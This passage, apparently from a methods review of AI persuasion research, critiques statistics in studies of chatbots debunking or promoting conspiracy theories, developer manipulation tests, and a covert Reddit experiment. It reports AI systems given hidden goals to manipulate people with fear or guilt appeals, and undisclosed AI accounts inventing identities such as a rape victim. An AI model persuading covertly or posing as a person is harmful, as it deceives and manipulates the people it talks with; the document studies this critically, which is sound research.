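| Everyone assigned | 50 people at 70, 50 at 90: average 80 | 50 people at 70, 50 at 90: average 80 | 0 |
| After the exclusion | 50 people at 70, 30 at 90: average 77.5 | 50 people at 70, 50 at 90: average 80 | 2.5-point fall |

The researchers applied the same rule to both groups, but it removed different kinds of people from each. If they had instead excluded people based on one-word answers given before random assignment, they would have removed similar people from both.

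Costello and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. They excluded people who had described no real conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50, or received an inaccurate summary, all of which they knew before the conversation began. Few people dropped out after assignment, and dropout rates did not differ detectably between groups. Applying such exclusion criteria inconsistently changes whom the result describes, but it should not create a false effect.

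Using GPT-4 Turbo to screen statements gives researchers room to choose. The team tried several versions of the instruction for deciding whether a description counted as a conspiracy theory, and only 60 per cent of statements qualified under every version. They used the version that best matched Costello's own judgement of 200 statements. Including only the 1,696 people whose statements qualified under every version raised the effects to 17.2 and 13.9 points. The choice made little difference here, but in a study with a p-value near 0.05 it could have determined whether the result was statistically significant.

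Preregistering the rule in words also leaves room for accidental inconsistencies. The researchers wrote in one part of the manuscript that they excluded people who rated their theory "below 50%", and in another that they excluded those who did not rate it above 50 per cent. Only the second version excludes someone at exactly 50. Such people are not rare. Dollman noted that the slider on the public website started at 50, so anyone who clicked straight through gave that rating. He also questioned the cutoff itself, since a fall from 40 to 20 is as much a change of mind as one from 80 to 40.

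Researchers can prevent both the bias and the ambiguity by registering the rule as code:

1. Write a script that decides whom to include using only answers given before random assignment.
2. Run it on pilot or invented data, including borderline cases such as a rating of exactly 50.
3. Register the script with the analysis plan.
4. Run the same script on the raw data, and copy the number of people remaining at each step straight into the article.

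Anyone can then rerun the script and compare the counts. If the researchers later want a different rule, they can report both results. The plan should also include an analysis of everyone assigned, whatever they did afterwards, with a stated method for handling missing answers.

### Replications by the same team

The original researchers have repeated the finding many times. Their article already included a replication in Study 2 and another with less attentive participants from a different survey company. In the second of these, belief fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group.

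The largest follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), also tested whether a chatbot could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. The team included Pennycook, Rand and researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it.

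The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in theirs. Random assignment supports the gap of 25.7 points between the two groups, but splitting it into 12.1 points for debunking and 13.6 for promotion assumes that beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. If everyone would have drifted down by 2 points anyway, the true effects were 10.1 points for debunking and 15.6 for promotion. The participants also differed from the committed believers of 2024, so the study partly tested whether the result generalises.

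Debunking also worked with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when arguing against a theory and raised it by 16 to 23 points when arguing for it. GPT-5.2 usually did not follow the instruction to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince.

Refusals like these create a real case of the exclusion problem. In the third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When assigned to promote a theory, it failed to promote it in 14.8 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Across everyone assigned to hear the case for a theory, belief rose by 4.6 points. Leaving out the failed attempts raises this increase to about 7.8 points.

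The first figure measures what happens when someone gives a model this instruction, and the second measures how persuasive the model is when it complies. The second can't be cleanly compared with the debunking group, because the model may have refused to defend the least plausible theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore worked out which theories in the debunking group the model would have refused to promote, and excluded those conversations too. The effect of debunking was then 3.1 points larger than that of promotion (p = 0.045), compared with about 6.4 points larger when they included everyone. This matching was exploratory, and the p-value is too close to 0.05 for the result to be strong evidence.

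The effect of exclusions was larger still in the fourth experiment, which measured what people would post on social media. Debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did in conversations where the model complied, but 28 times as much among everyone assigned. The larger ratio is due in large part to GPT-5.2's refusals, which left the effect of promotion close to zero.

Other experiments apply the method to particular theories. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations reduced that belief more than either a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Because the plain statement also indicated the answer the researchers seemed to want, this comparison helps show whether the conversations did more than prompt people to give that answer.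 Tailoring arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to the information people cited.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested chatbot conversations with 789 adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reported this month that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, where the original authors work, had shown that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories as they emerge.

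Three more studies build directly on the 2024 design:

- *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people and found the effect robust to most of the changes.
- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking with a human.
- ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting fall in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs and more favourable views of Jews. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

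These experiments make it very unlikely that the 2024 result was a fluke or depended on a few spliced rows. They do less to rule out a mistake that the same researchers might repeat, such as a flaw in shared survey software or in how they word the main question.

### Replications by other people

The closest independent replications come from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. He told Retraction Watch that he and his students had obtained the same results in two experiments. The report includes no sample sizes or estimates, so how closely the results agree is hard to judge.

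*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) is by a separate team but tested a different treatment. The chatbot asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory rather than presenting them with facts. Their conviction weakened, but so did the conviction of people who reflected without the chatbot. The researchers cautioned that the believers who pose the greatest social problems may be immune.

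Reflection alone probably doesn't explain the result in *Science*. Everyone in that study, including the control group, wrote down their theory and the evidence for it before giving a first rating, so any softening from this exercise should already have been present in both groups' first ratings. Three rounds of debate may still prompt more reflection than writing down one's reasons, and this may contribute to the effect.

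DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on mistaken economic claims offers some independent support from a related subject, but every participant talked with the persuasive chatbot.

A full independent replication would need relatively few participants. The published interval for Study 2 implies that final ratings varied by about 22 points around what the first ratings predicted. A team would need only about 70 people per group for 90 per cent power to detect an effect of 12.3 points, or about 270 per group to detect one half as large. Testing the two-month result would require recruiting more people to allow for dropout. That result most needs independent checking, given how quickly other persuasive effects have faded.

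### A real effect with the wrong numbers

The conspiracy study had the opposite problem to LaCour's canvassing study, in that some of its published numbers did not reproduce but the effect has kept appearing in new data. A failure to reproduce is therefore a reason to look for the error and work out how much depends on it, but does not by itself show that the finding is false. Errors in the original numbers still matter after a successful replication, because anyone planning a new study or pooling old ones needs the correct sample sizes and standard errors.

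Outsiders discovered the problems by comparing the article with its dataset, which they could do only because the authors had posted the data. The authors could repair the analysis because they had kept the raw files. Had they shared nothing, the article might still carry its original figures and its prize without any warning. This creates an uncomfortable incentive to withhold data, since researchers who share it expose themselves to corrections that more secretive colleagues avoid.

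Nyhan argued that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting an article. *Science* could have found the mismatched values this way. It would have been less likely to notice the screening problem, because code can run without errors while applying a different rule from the one in the text, and finding that kind of discrepancy requires someone to compare the two.

The new data archive makes such a comparison much easier. It defines every column in its main tables and lists the number of participants expected at each stage of screening. The companion package contains the code, the exact software versions and the inputs needed to rebuild the dataset. It also stores the earlier outputs of GPT-4 Turbo, which helped determine who counted as a believer, because a later model given the same descriptions might produce a different sample.

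## Persuasion tests by AI developers and machine-learning researchers

Psychologists and political scientists led most of the experiments described so far. Machine-learning researchers also measure how persuasive models are, and so do AI companies, often to judge whether a new model is safe to release. Both groups usually test systems on fixed sets of questions, which are easy to rerun, and have paid less attention to how many people an experiment needs. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues warned that underpowered experiments were common in natural language processing, and found that the typical study with human raters was too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often study.

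### Anthropic's study of 2024

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, a study of whether newer and larger models write more persuasive arguments. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims for each, 56 in total. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts, including a "deceptive" prompt that let them make up facts and sources.

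The study's 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. Three people read each argument. A model's score was the average change in rating across all claims and four prompts. The team compared every pair of sources with t-tests and applied a false discovery rate correction. The human writers scored highest, followed by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

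Three ratings are too few to estimate a single argument's persuasiveness precisely. If changes in rating have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three has a standard error of 0.58 points, which is large given that most participants moved by 0 or 1. The averages for whole models are much more precise. If each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt, it received 672 ratings, against 504 for the human writers. Groups of that size give 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or a little under 3 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. The correction for multiple tests increases the detectable difference. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect like the 2.29 pp gain from the instruction to use facts in the UK experiments.

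Anthropic summarised the result as "roughly as persuasive as humans", and Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) dropped the "roughly". A non-significant difference supports either wording only if the confidence interval is narrow. Anthropic's chart showed error bars of one standard error on either side of each average, which are easy to misread. When two such bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16.

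Anthropic also reported that models become more persuasive as they grow larger and more capable, based on two compact models and three larger ones. If all five had been equally persuasive, there would still have been a one-in-twelve chance that, in both classes, each newer model scored higher than the one before it. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 25,982 Americans that began the same month, concluded that increasing model size would soon stop making static messages more persuasive. Both findings can be true, because successive generations of Claude differ in training as well as size.

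The post mentions no preregistration or power analysis. The researchers had the most leeway in how they combined the four prompts' results. Averaging them is defensible, but the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, and reporting each model's best prompt might have put Opus ahead of the human writers. A dated plan would have let readers check that averaging was intended from the start.

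The control condition was also weak. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. But people are unlikely to change their minds about such facts in any case, so the control could not measure how much their ratings on a topic such as space exploration would drift without any persuasion, or how far they wanted to please the researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have felt obliged to report a change. That would inflate every score, though it should matter less for comparisons between models.

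The team also acknowledged that they had tested only single messages, that the human writers were not experts, that the topics were mostly American, and that they had not measured lasting effects or behaviour. They released the claims, arguments and ratings, which other researchers have since used to train more persuasive models.

### What developers measure now

Developers have since made persuasion part of their safety testing, but they measure different things. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*, OpenAI compared its models' arguments with those of Reddit users and rated the persuasion risk as "Medium". This kind of ranking is hard to interpret because it does not measure how many people changed their minds, and if most Reddit arguments are about equally persuasive, a tiny improvement could lift a model past many of them. Shanghai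 AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas.

FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In an earlier report, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, FAR.AI argued that developers should measure attempts as well as success. A safety test needs both measures because a highly persuasive model that always refuses is less dangerous than a fairly persuasive one that never refuses.

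Google DeepMind (2026) published the details of a large test with human participants and explained that its human experiments are the foundation for how it tests models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) had added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists such manipulation as one of four main risk domains.

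*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine persuasion experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with the same model when it had the goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The team then measured participants' opinions and their behaviour, such as whether they signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus.

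Akbulut and colleagues report more informative statistics than Anthropic did. They give odds ratios with 95 per cent confidence intervals and correct their main tests for multiple comparisons, but they mention no preregistration or power analysis. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome were twice as high with the chatbot as with the cards. The table shows how many people "strengthened" their belief, among those who were neutral or already leaned towards the position the chatbot or cards supported. I calculated the percentages from the published counts.

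| Domain | Cards | AI with manipulative instructions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

Akbulut and colleagues concluded that manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. The odds ratios support this, but the AI strengthened the largest share of beliefs in health and the smallest in finance. The order reverses because the odds ratios compare the AI with cards, which changed few minds in finance and many in health. The team noted that the health cards took the form of reviews from focus groups, which participants may have found more appealing.

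A belief counted as strengthened only if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the 0 to 100 scale. Someone who started at 90 needed to move 5 points, and someone who started at 50 needed to move 25. Turning the rating into a yes or no discards information, so the experiment needs more participants for the same power. A different cut-off could have given different results, which is a good reason to preregister it publicly.

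Akbulut and colleagues inferred that more manipulation does not necessarily mean more success, which goes further than their tests support. They often found no significant difference in outcomes between manipulative and non-manipulative instructions, although Gemini used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of policy replies with the manipulative instructions and 8.8 per cent without them. However, the manipulative instructions did better in all six comparisons of belief change. Overall, about 55 per cent of people moved in the intended direction with those instructions and 49 per cent without, a difference of roughly five standard errors. This is an after-the-fact calculation, and much of the gap comes from health, where people found the model without those instructions less helpful. Even so, the results are a poor basis for thinking that the instructions made no difference.

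The team also found that outcomes differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, and suggested that manipulation results from one region may not hold in another. Their test pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often people in each country changed their beliefs or acted. Indians may simply be more willing to sign petitions, with or without a chatbot. To show that the chatbot's effect differs between countries, researchers must compare the chatbot with the cards within each country, then test whether that difference varies by country. This is a test of an interaction, which needs a much larger sample.

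### Is planning worth the trouble?

Critics of machine-learning studies object to small human samples, missing power calculations, prompts and metrics chosen after the results are known, and scores reported without any measure of uncertainty. Researchers can reasonably reply that much of this work is exploratory. In early 2024, for example, nobody knew which prompts made Claude persuasive, and Anthropic found out by trying several. This defence is valid only if the researchers describe their study as exploratory.

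Another common reply is that models change too quickly for elaborate planning. That is a good reason not to wait months for a journal to review a plan, but it doesn't justify skipping ordinary preregistration, which takes an afternoon, or using a small sample, since online recruitment is fast.

Low power is especially worrying in a safety test because the reassuring result is usually a null one. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, using 100 people for each, and ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjusting for people's first answers. If the new model is 5 pp more persuasive, the test will miss the difference half the time. A smaller study would miss it more often, making the model look safer. With about 270 people per model, the test would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developer should also report the upper end of the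 confidence interval, which indicates how much more persuasive the new model could plausibly be.

### A planned sample for the wrong comparison

Some machine-learning researchers do calculate sample sizes. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how different kinds of training affect persuasiveness. They started with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a version that refuses fewer requests. They trained it in three stages:

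1. They trained it on conspiracy websites, because it still refused to write persuasive texts without this.
2. They trained it on the claims and arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study.
3. They used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of arguments and trains it to favour the more persuasive one.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Three groups read texts from the model after one, two or all three stages, a fourth read texts from GPT-4, and a control group read neutral texts. Everyone rated ten political issues before and after reading.

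The team had planned for 731 people, or about 146 in each of five groups, to get 95 per cent power for an effect of f = 0.16, where f is the spread of the group averages relative to the spread of individual answers. This calculation was for a test of whether any of the five averages differ, but the hypotheses were about particular pairs, such as the model before and after preference optimisation. With 146 people per group, a comparison of two groups has 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations. For a difference of 0.15, the figure DiGiuseppe and Robison used, power would be about 25 per cent.

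The expected effect also came from a study of a different question. Dalmiere and colleagues took the 81 per cent increase in odds from the GPT-4 debates and converted it to d = 0.33, then to f = 0.16. That increase was the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over a human debater, so it is a poor guide to what an extra stage of training adds. The conversion to f was also optimistic. Halving d is correct for two groups, but with five groups, a largest gap of 0.33 gives f = 0.16 only if the averages cluster at the two extremes. If three of the groups fell in the middle, f would be about 0.10, and the study would need about 1,700 people for the same power.

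| Comparison | Standardised effect (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Training on persuasive arguments, against conspiracy training alone | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Adding preference optimisation, against not adding it | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, against neutral texts | −0.01 | 0.94 |

The benefit of training on persuasive arguments would remain significant after a Holm correction for three tests. The null result for preference optimisation is much less certain. Dalmiere and colleagues write in their abstract that preference optimisation "provided no additional benefit", but the published averages imply an interval for its effect of about −0.05 to 0.06 points on the rating scale. Training on persuasive arguments had added 0.08 points, so preference optimisation could have increased that gain by more than three quarters. The researchers note later in the paper that they would need an equivalence test to conclude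 that it has no effect. Such a test checks whether the interval lies entirely within a range that the researchers have declared negligible.

Preference optimisation might also have failed here because the model learned partly from noise. To find pairs of better and worse arguments, the team compared changes in rating in Anthropic's data and kept pairs that differed by more than 2 points. They apparently used individual readers' ratings, so one of two equally good arguments could beat the other by that much because its reader was easier to persuade. The result is therefore weak evidence of what preference optimisation could do with better data.

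The comparison with GPT-4 is also flawed, because each "neutral" control text asserted the claim in a single sentence, for example that the US should expand the Supreme Court. The control group therefore measured the effect of a bare assertion rather than of no persuasion. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 did poorly because general-purpose models need personalisation or special prompts to persuade, but acknowledged that they had used both for their GPT-4 texts.

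Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they called an oversight. They guarantee that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and they have posted the data, but readers have no dated record of the plan to check. A preregistered plan would have been useful because the main analysis assumed that people's initial attitudes related to attitude change in the same way in every group, which turned out to be false. The researchers added another analysis and clearly labelled it as influenced by the results. Some of its figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. For example, it puts GPT-4 0.127 points ahead of the neutral texts for people with typical initial attitudes, although the two groups' average changes were almost identical.

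### What to fix when the treatment is a model

A persuasion experiment has to specify the version of the model as well as its name, because versions with the same name can differ in persuasiveness. The UK experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared them directly, the later one was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive, roughly the same gain the team found from replacing a static message with a conversation.

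Suppose a team tests "GPT-4o" without personal information in February and with it in April, and the company updates the model in between. The team could find a 3.5 pp benefit from personalisation even if there was none. Running both conditions at the same time would prevent this bias, but the team would still have measured the average effect of two versions of the model.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for recording such details. The template is for experiments in which AI systems replace human participants, for example in economic games, but most of it also applies when a model is the persuader. The table adapts it to persuasion studies.

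| What to fix | What the plan should contain |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact dated version, or the file's unique fingerprint for an open model, and the dates of use |
| Instructions | The full text of every prompt, word for word |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, maximum length, and when to retry |
| Refusals | Whether to keep, retry or separately report conversations in which the model refuses |
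| Topics | The full list, or a rule for drawing topics at random |
| Scoring model | Its version and prompt, and how it compares with human judgement |
| Pilot history | How many models and prompts the team tried beforehand |

The instructions include the system prompt, which a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models’ Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, found that changing the persona in this prompt substantially changed how persuasive Llama 3's language was, even when they asked it only to paraphrase a text. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a high temperature, the same prompt can produce quite different arguments each time, so the results of a study that uses one text per topic depend partly on which text the model happened to generate.

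Refusals can change a result considerably, as they did in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, so the preregistered plan should state whether the main analysis includes them. This matters most when researchers compare companies' models on harmful topics, because a model that usually refuses will seem unpersuasive if the analysis includes its refusals.

The topic can affect persuasion more than the model does. In the study of training stages, average attitude change ranged from 0.02 points on whether social media make people stupid to 0.22 on statehood for Washington DC and Puerto Rico. This difference was larger than that between any two training stages. Dalmiere and colleagues chose topics because opinions on them had changed most in the GPT-4 debates. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it makes the average a poor estimate of persuasion on politics in general.

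The company may withdraw a fixed snapshot before the study ends. Researchers can state in the plan what they will do if that happens, for example stop the study, or start a new block of participants with the replacement and analyse that block separately. Saving every conversation also lets others examine the treatment after the model is gone.

### Experiments too cheap to preregister?

Vaccaro demonstrates the need for a plan with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The experiment tested nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the right answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 combinations. Results from some combinations suggested that models anchor more strongly than people, others that they do not anchor at all, and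 others that their estimates move away from the anchor. A researcher could report only three models with similar results, leave out the other six and call the finding robust.

The demonstration shows how much freedom a researcher has when each extra test costs pennies. It does not establish how often researchers use that freedom, and some of the variation may be real, since models can differ in how they respond to anchors.

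Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a good result, and that sharing the final code does not reveal the versions that failed. Both points are right, but preregistration does not prevent such a search, because a researcher can run it in an afternoon and register the winning version that evening. Under the template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which helps only if they answer honestly.

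Preregistration is harder to game when the participants are human. A team can try a thousand prompts on simulated people for very little money, but it has to pay real people for each test, and the recruitment company has a record of it. Persuasion researchers can therefore experiment freely on simulated people and then register one version before recruiting anyone. Vaccaro also suggests registering a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results, which suits researchers who want to make a claim about language models in general rather than about one version of a model.

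### Models as judges and stand-ins

Many developers would like to replace human participants with models, because simulated participants cost less and nobody is manipulated. In 2024, Anthropic asked models to rate claims before and after reading an argument, but their scores did not correlate well with those of real people. The team suspected that models rated their own arguments higher than human ones, or agreed too readily with whatever they read. Either bias could change a study's conclusion. For example, a model that overrates its own arguments could rank Claude above the human writers, even though real readers had found the humans slightly more persuasive.

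Google DeepMind used simulated people for a narrower purpose, to measure how often Gemini uses manipulative techniques. With the manipulative instructions, Gemini used them in 64.5 per cent of replies to simulated people and 30.3 per cent of replies to real people. Without those instructions, the rates were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent. Manipulation was more frequent with the instructions in both groups, but the simulated rates were more than double the real ones. A developer could use the simulations to compare two sets of instructions, but not to check whether a model stays below a fixed limit, such as manipulating in fewer than 10 per cent of replies.

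A model was also used to classify replies as manipulative or not. Its labels matched those of experts 94.8 per cent of the time on clear cases, but matched those of human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time on a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Akbulut and colleagues noted that experts agreed more with the model than with laypeople on these harder cases. But agreement between experts and the model was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The category seems unclear, and a different judge could classify borderline replies differently and produce quite different rates of manipulation.

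Models are more reliable at simpler tasks. GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims in the UK conversations correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Counting claims requires less interpretation than deciding whether a remark about crime exaggerates a real danger.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends checking a scoring model by adjusting its prompt on examples that people have already coded, then freezing the prompt and testing it on other examples. A prompt tuned to agree with one set of examples will look better on that set than it really is. Lin also warns against treating repeated outputs from one model as independent participants. A thousand outputs from the same model share its biases, so the confidence interval can be very narrow around the wrong answer.

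Checks of an AI judge against human coding should cover every model whose conversations the judge will score. The check in the UK experiments covered only GPT-4o. Researchers can have people code a random sample of conversations from each model, then repeat the analysis with a judge from another company. If the two judges rank the models differently, researchers should report both rankings, because the result depends on the choice of judge.

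## Two field experiments: hidden persuasion on Reddit and in a chatbot

Researchers paid people to have nearly all the conversations described so far. Participants knew they were in a study and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention. Field experiments test persuasion where people already spend time, which is closer to the situation that worries election regulators. Two preregistered field experiments with language models have had very different results. On a debating forum, undisclosed AI accounts seemed to change minds several times as often as human commenters did. In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views hardly changed those views.

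### Secret AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a user's mind, even partly, the user awards it a "delta" (∆). From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 of these posts without telling anyone. The researchers, who have not made their names public, summarised their results in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, while the experiment was still running.

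A computer randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

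The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content before it went online.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

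The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. They also wrote that the personalised version, which ranked in the 99th percentile of users, was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk.

### Nobody randomised the humans

The human figure comes from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer, when, and how much effort to put in. The AI accounts replied only to posts that a model classified as answerable with knowledge from before 2024, so they skipped arguments about recent news. The researchers adjusted for how soon each comment appeared and found similar results across topics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences.

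The method of counting may also have favoured AI. The AI accounts usually left one comment per post, whereas the human rate is a share of all direct replies, so posts with more replies weigh more heavily in it. Suppose the forum has two posts, one with 10 human replies and one with 90, and each post's author awards one delta to a human. The human rate is 2 per cent. An AI as persuasive as the average commenter on each post would have a 10 per cent chance of a delta on the first and about a 1 per cent chance on the second. Its average would be 5.6 per cent, nearly three times the human rate. The researchers mention no correction for this.

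A fair comparison would have required recruiting human writers and using a computer to assign each post a human or an AI reply. The researchers could also have left a random set of posts alone to test whether adding an AI comment made the original posters more likely to change their minds.

AI may well have been more persuasive than most users anyway. The gap is large, and the personalised version had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of "experts", users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But the size of its advantage is an observational estimate, not an experimental one, even if the whole study is called preregistered.

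The differences between the AI conditions do rest on random assignment, but they are much less striking. Personal details raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −7 to 10 if each condition had about 160 of the analysed posts. The community-aligned model did worse than the personalised and generic ones, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04, but neither difference is quite significant after a Holm correction for three comparisons.

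Even these comparisons could be biased, because the researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts that someone later deleted. The deletions happened after random assignment. If one kind of comment annoyed more people into deleting their posts, more of its failed attempts at persuasion would be excluded, and it would look more persuasive than it was. The abstract does not list deletions by condition.

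Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut AI's overall success rate from about 15 to 7 per cent, still more than double the human figure. The Decoder reported 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 8 per cent, but those comments may include follow-up replies to the same authors.

### Consent and the decision not to publish

The researchers' accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The forum bans undisclosed AI content (Ho, 2025). According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

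The moderators also objected that the researchers had changed the protocol. They wrote in their public announcement that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on general values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it defended publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. It later told the news site 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

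Preregistration could not have prevented these problems. Registries store dated plans, but nobody there checks whether participants have consented or whether an ethics committee has seen the latest version. A registered report might have helped more, because reviewers could have objected to the lack of consent and of a human comparison condition before anyone posted a comment.

The decision not to publish denied the researchers a reward for breaking the rules, but their claim remains in circulation. Linch cites the 98th percentile as a sign that standard tests underestimate how persuasive models are. Linch also considers the study more realistic because of its dishonesty, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a good reason to study such tactics, but it does not fix the study's comparison with humans. Without a full article, readers also have little to check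 the claim against.

Most of the comments are available because Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or experience as a survivor, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. All such claims by an AI are false. The comparison with humans therefore mixes the persuasiveness of the AI's arguments with that of its invented life stories.

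The released comments are not labelled by which of the three conditions they belonged to, so outsiders cannot recalculate the randomised comparisons or check whether the personalised comments contained more lies. Jaidka and Ahmed also reported that AI appealed to authority far more often than human commenters, but they took the human figures from earlier studies of other discussions. They call a comparison within the same discussions a priority for future work.

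### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

Joshua Kalla, who had helped uncover the canvassing fraud, used a stronger design to study hidden persuasion. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 participants, whom a computer randomly assigned to three arms:

- The stealth arm used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
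- The control arm used the same kind of chatbot without the modification.
- The open-persuasion arm also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equaled 1 and 21 percentage points.

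The open-persuasion arm is in effect a survey experiment inside the field experiment. The participants came from the same pool and both effects share a control group, so the comparison is much more informative than one between a new field result and an old survey. The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 is far too large to be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

The abstract, dated 26 November 2026, omits confidence intervals, how many people dropped out, and how often the policy came up in conversation. All three affect how to interpret the small number.

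### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

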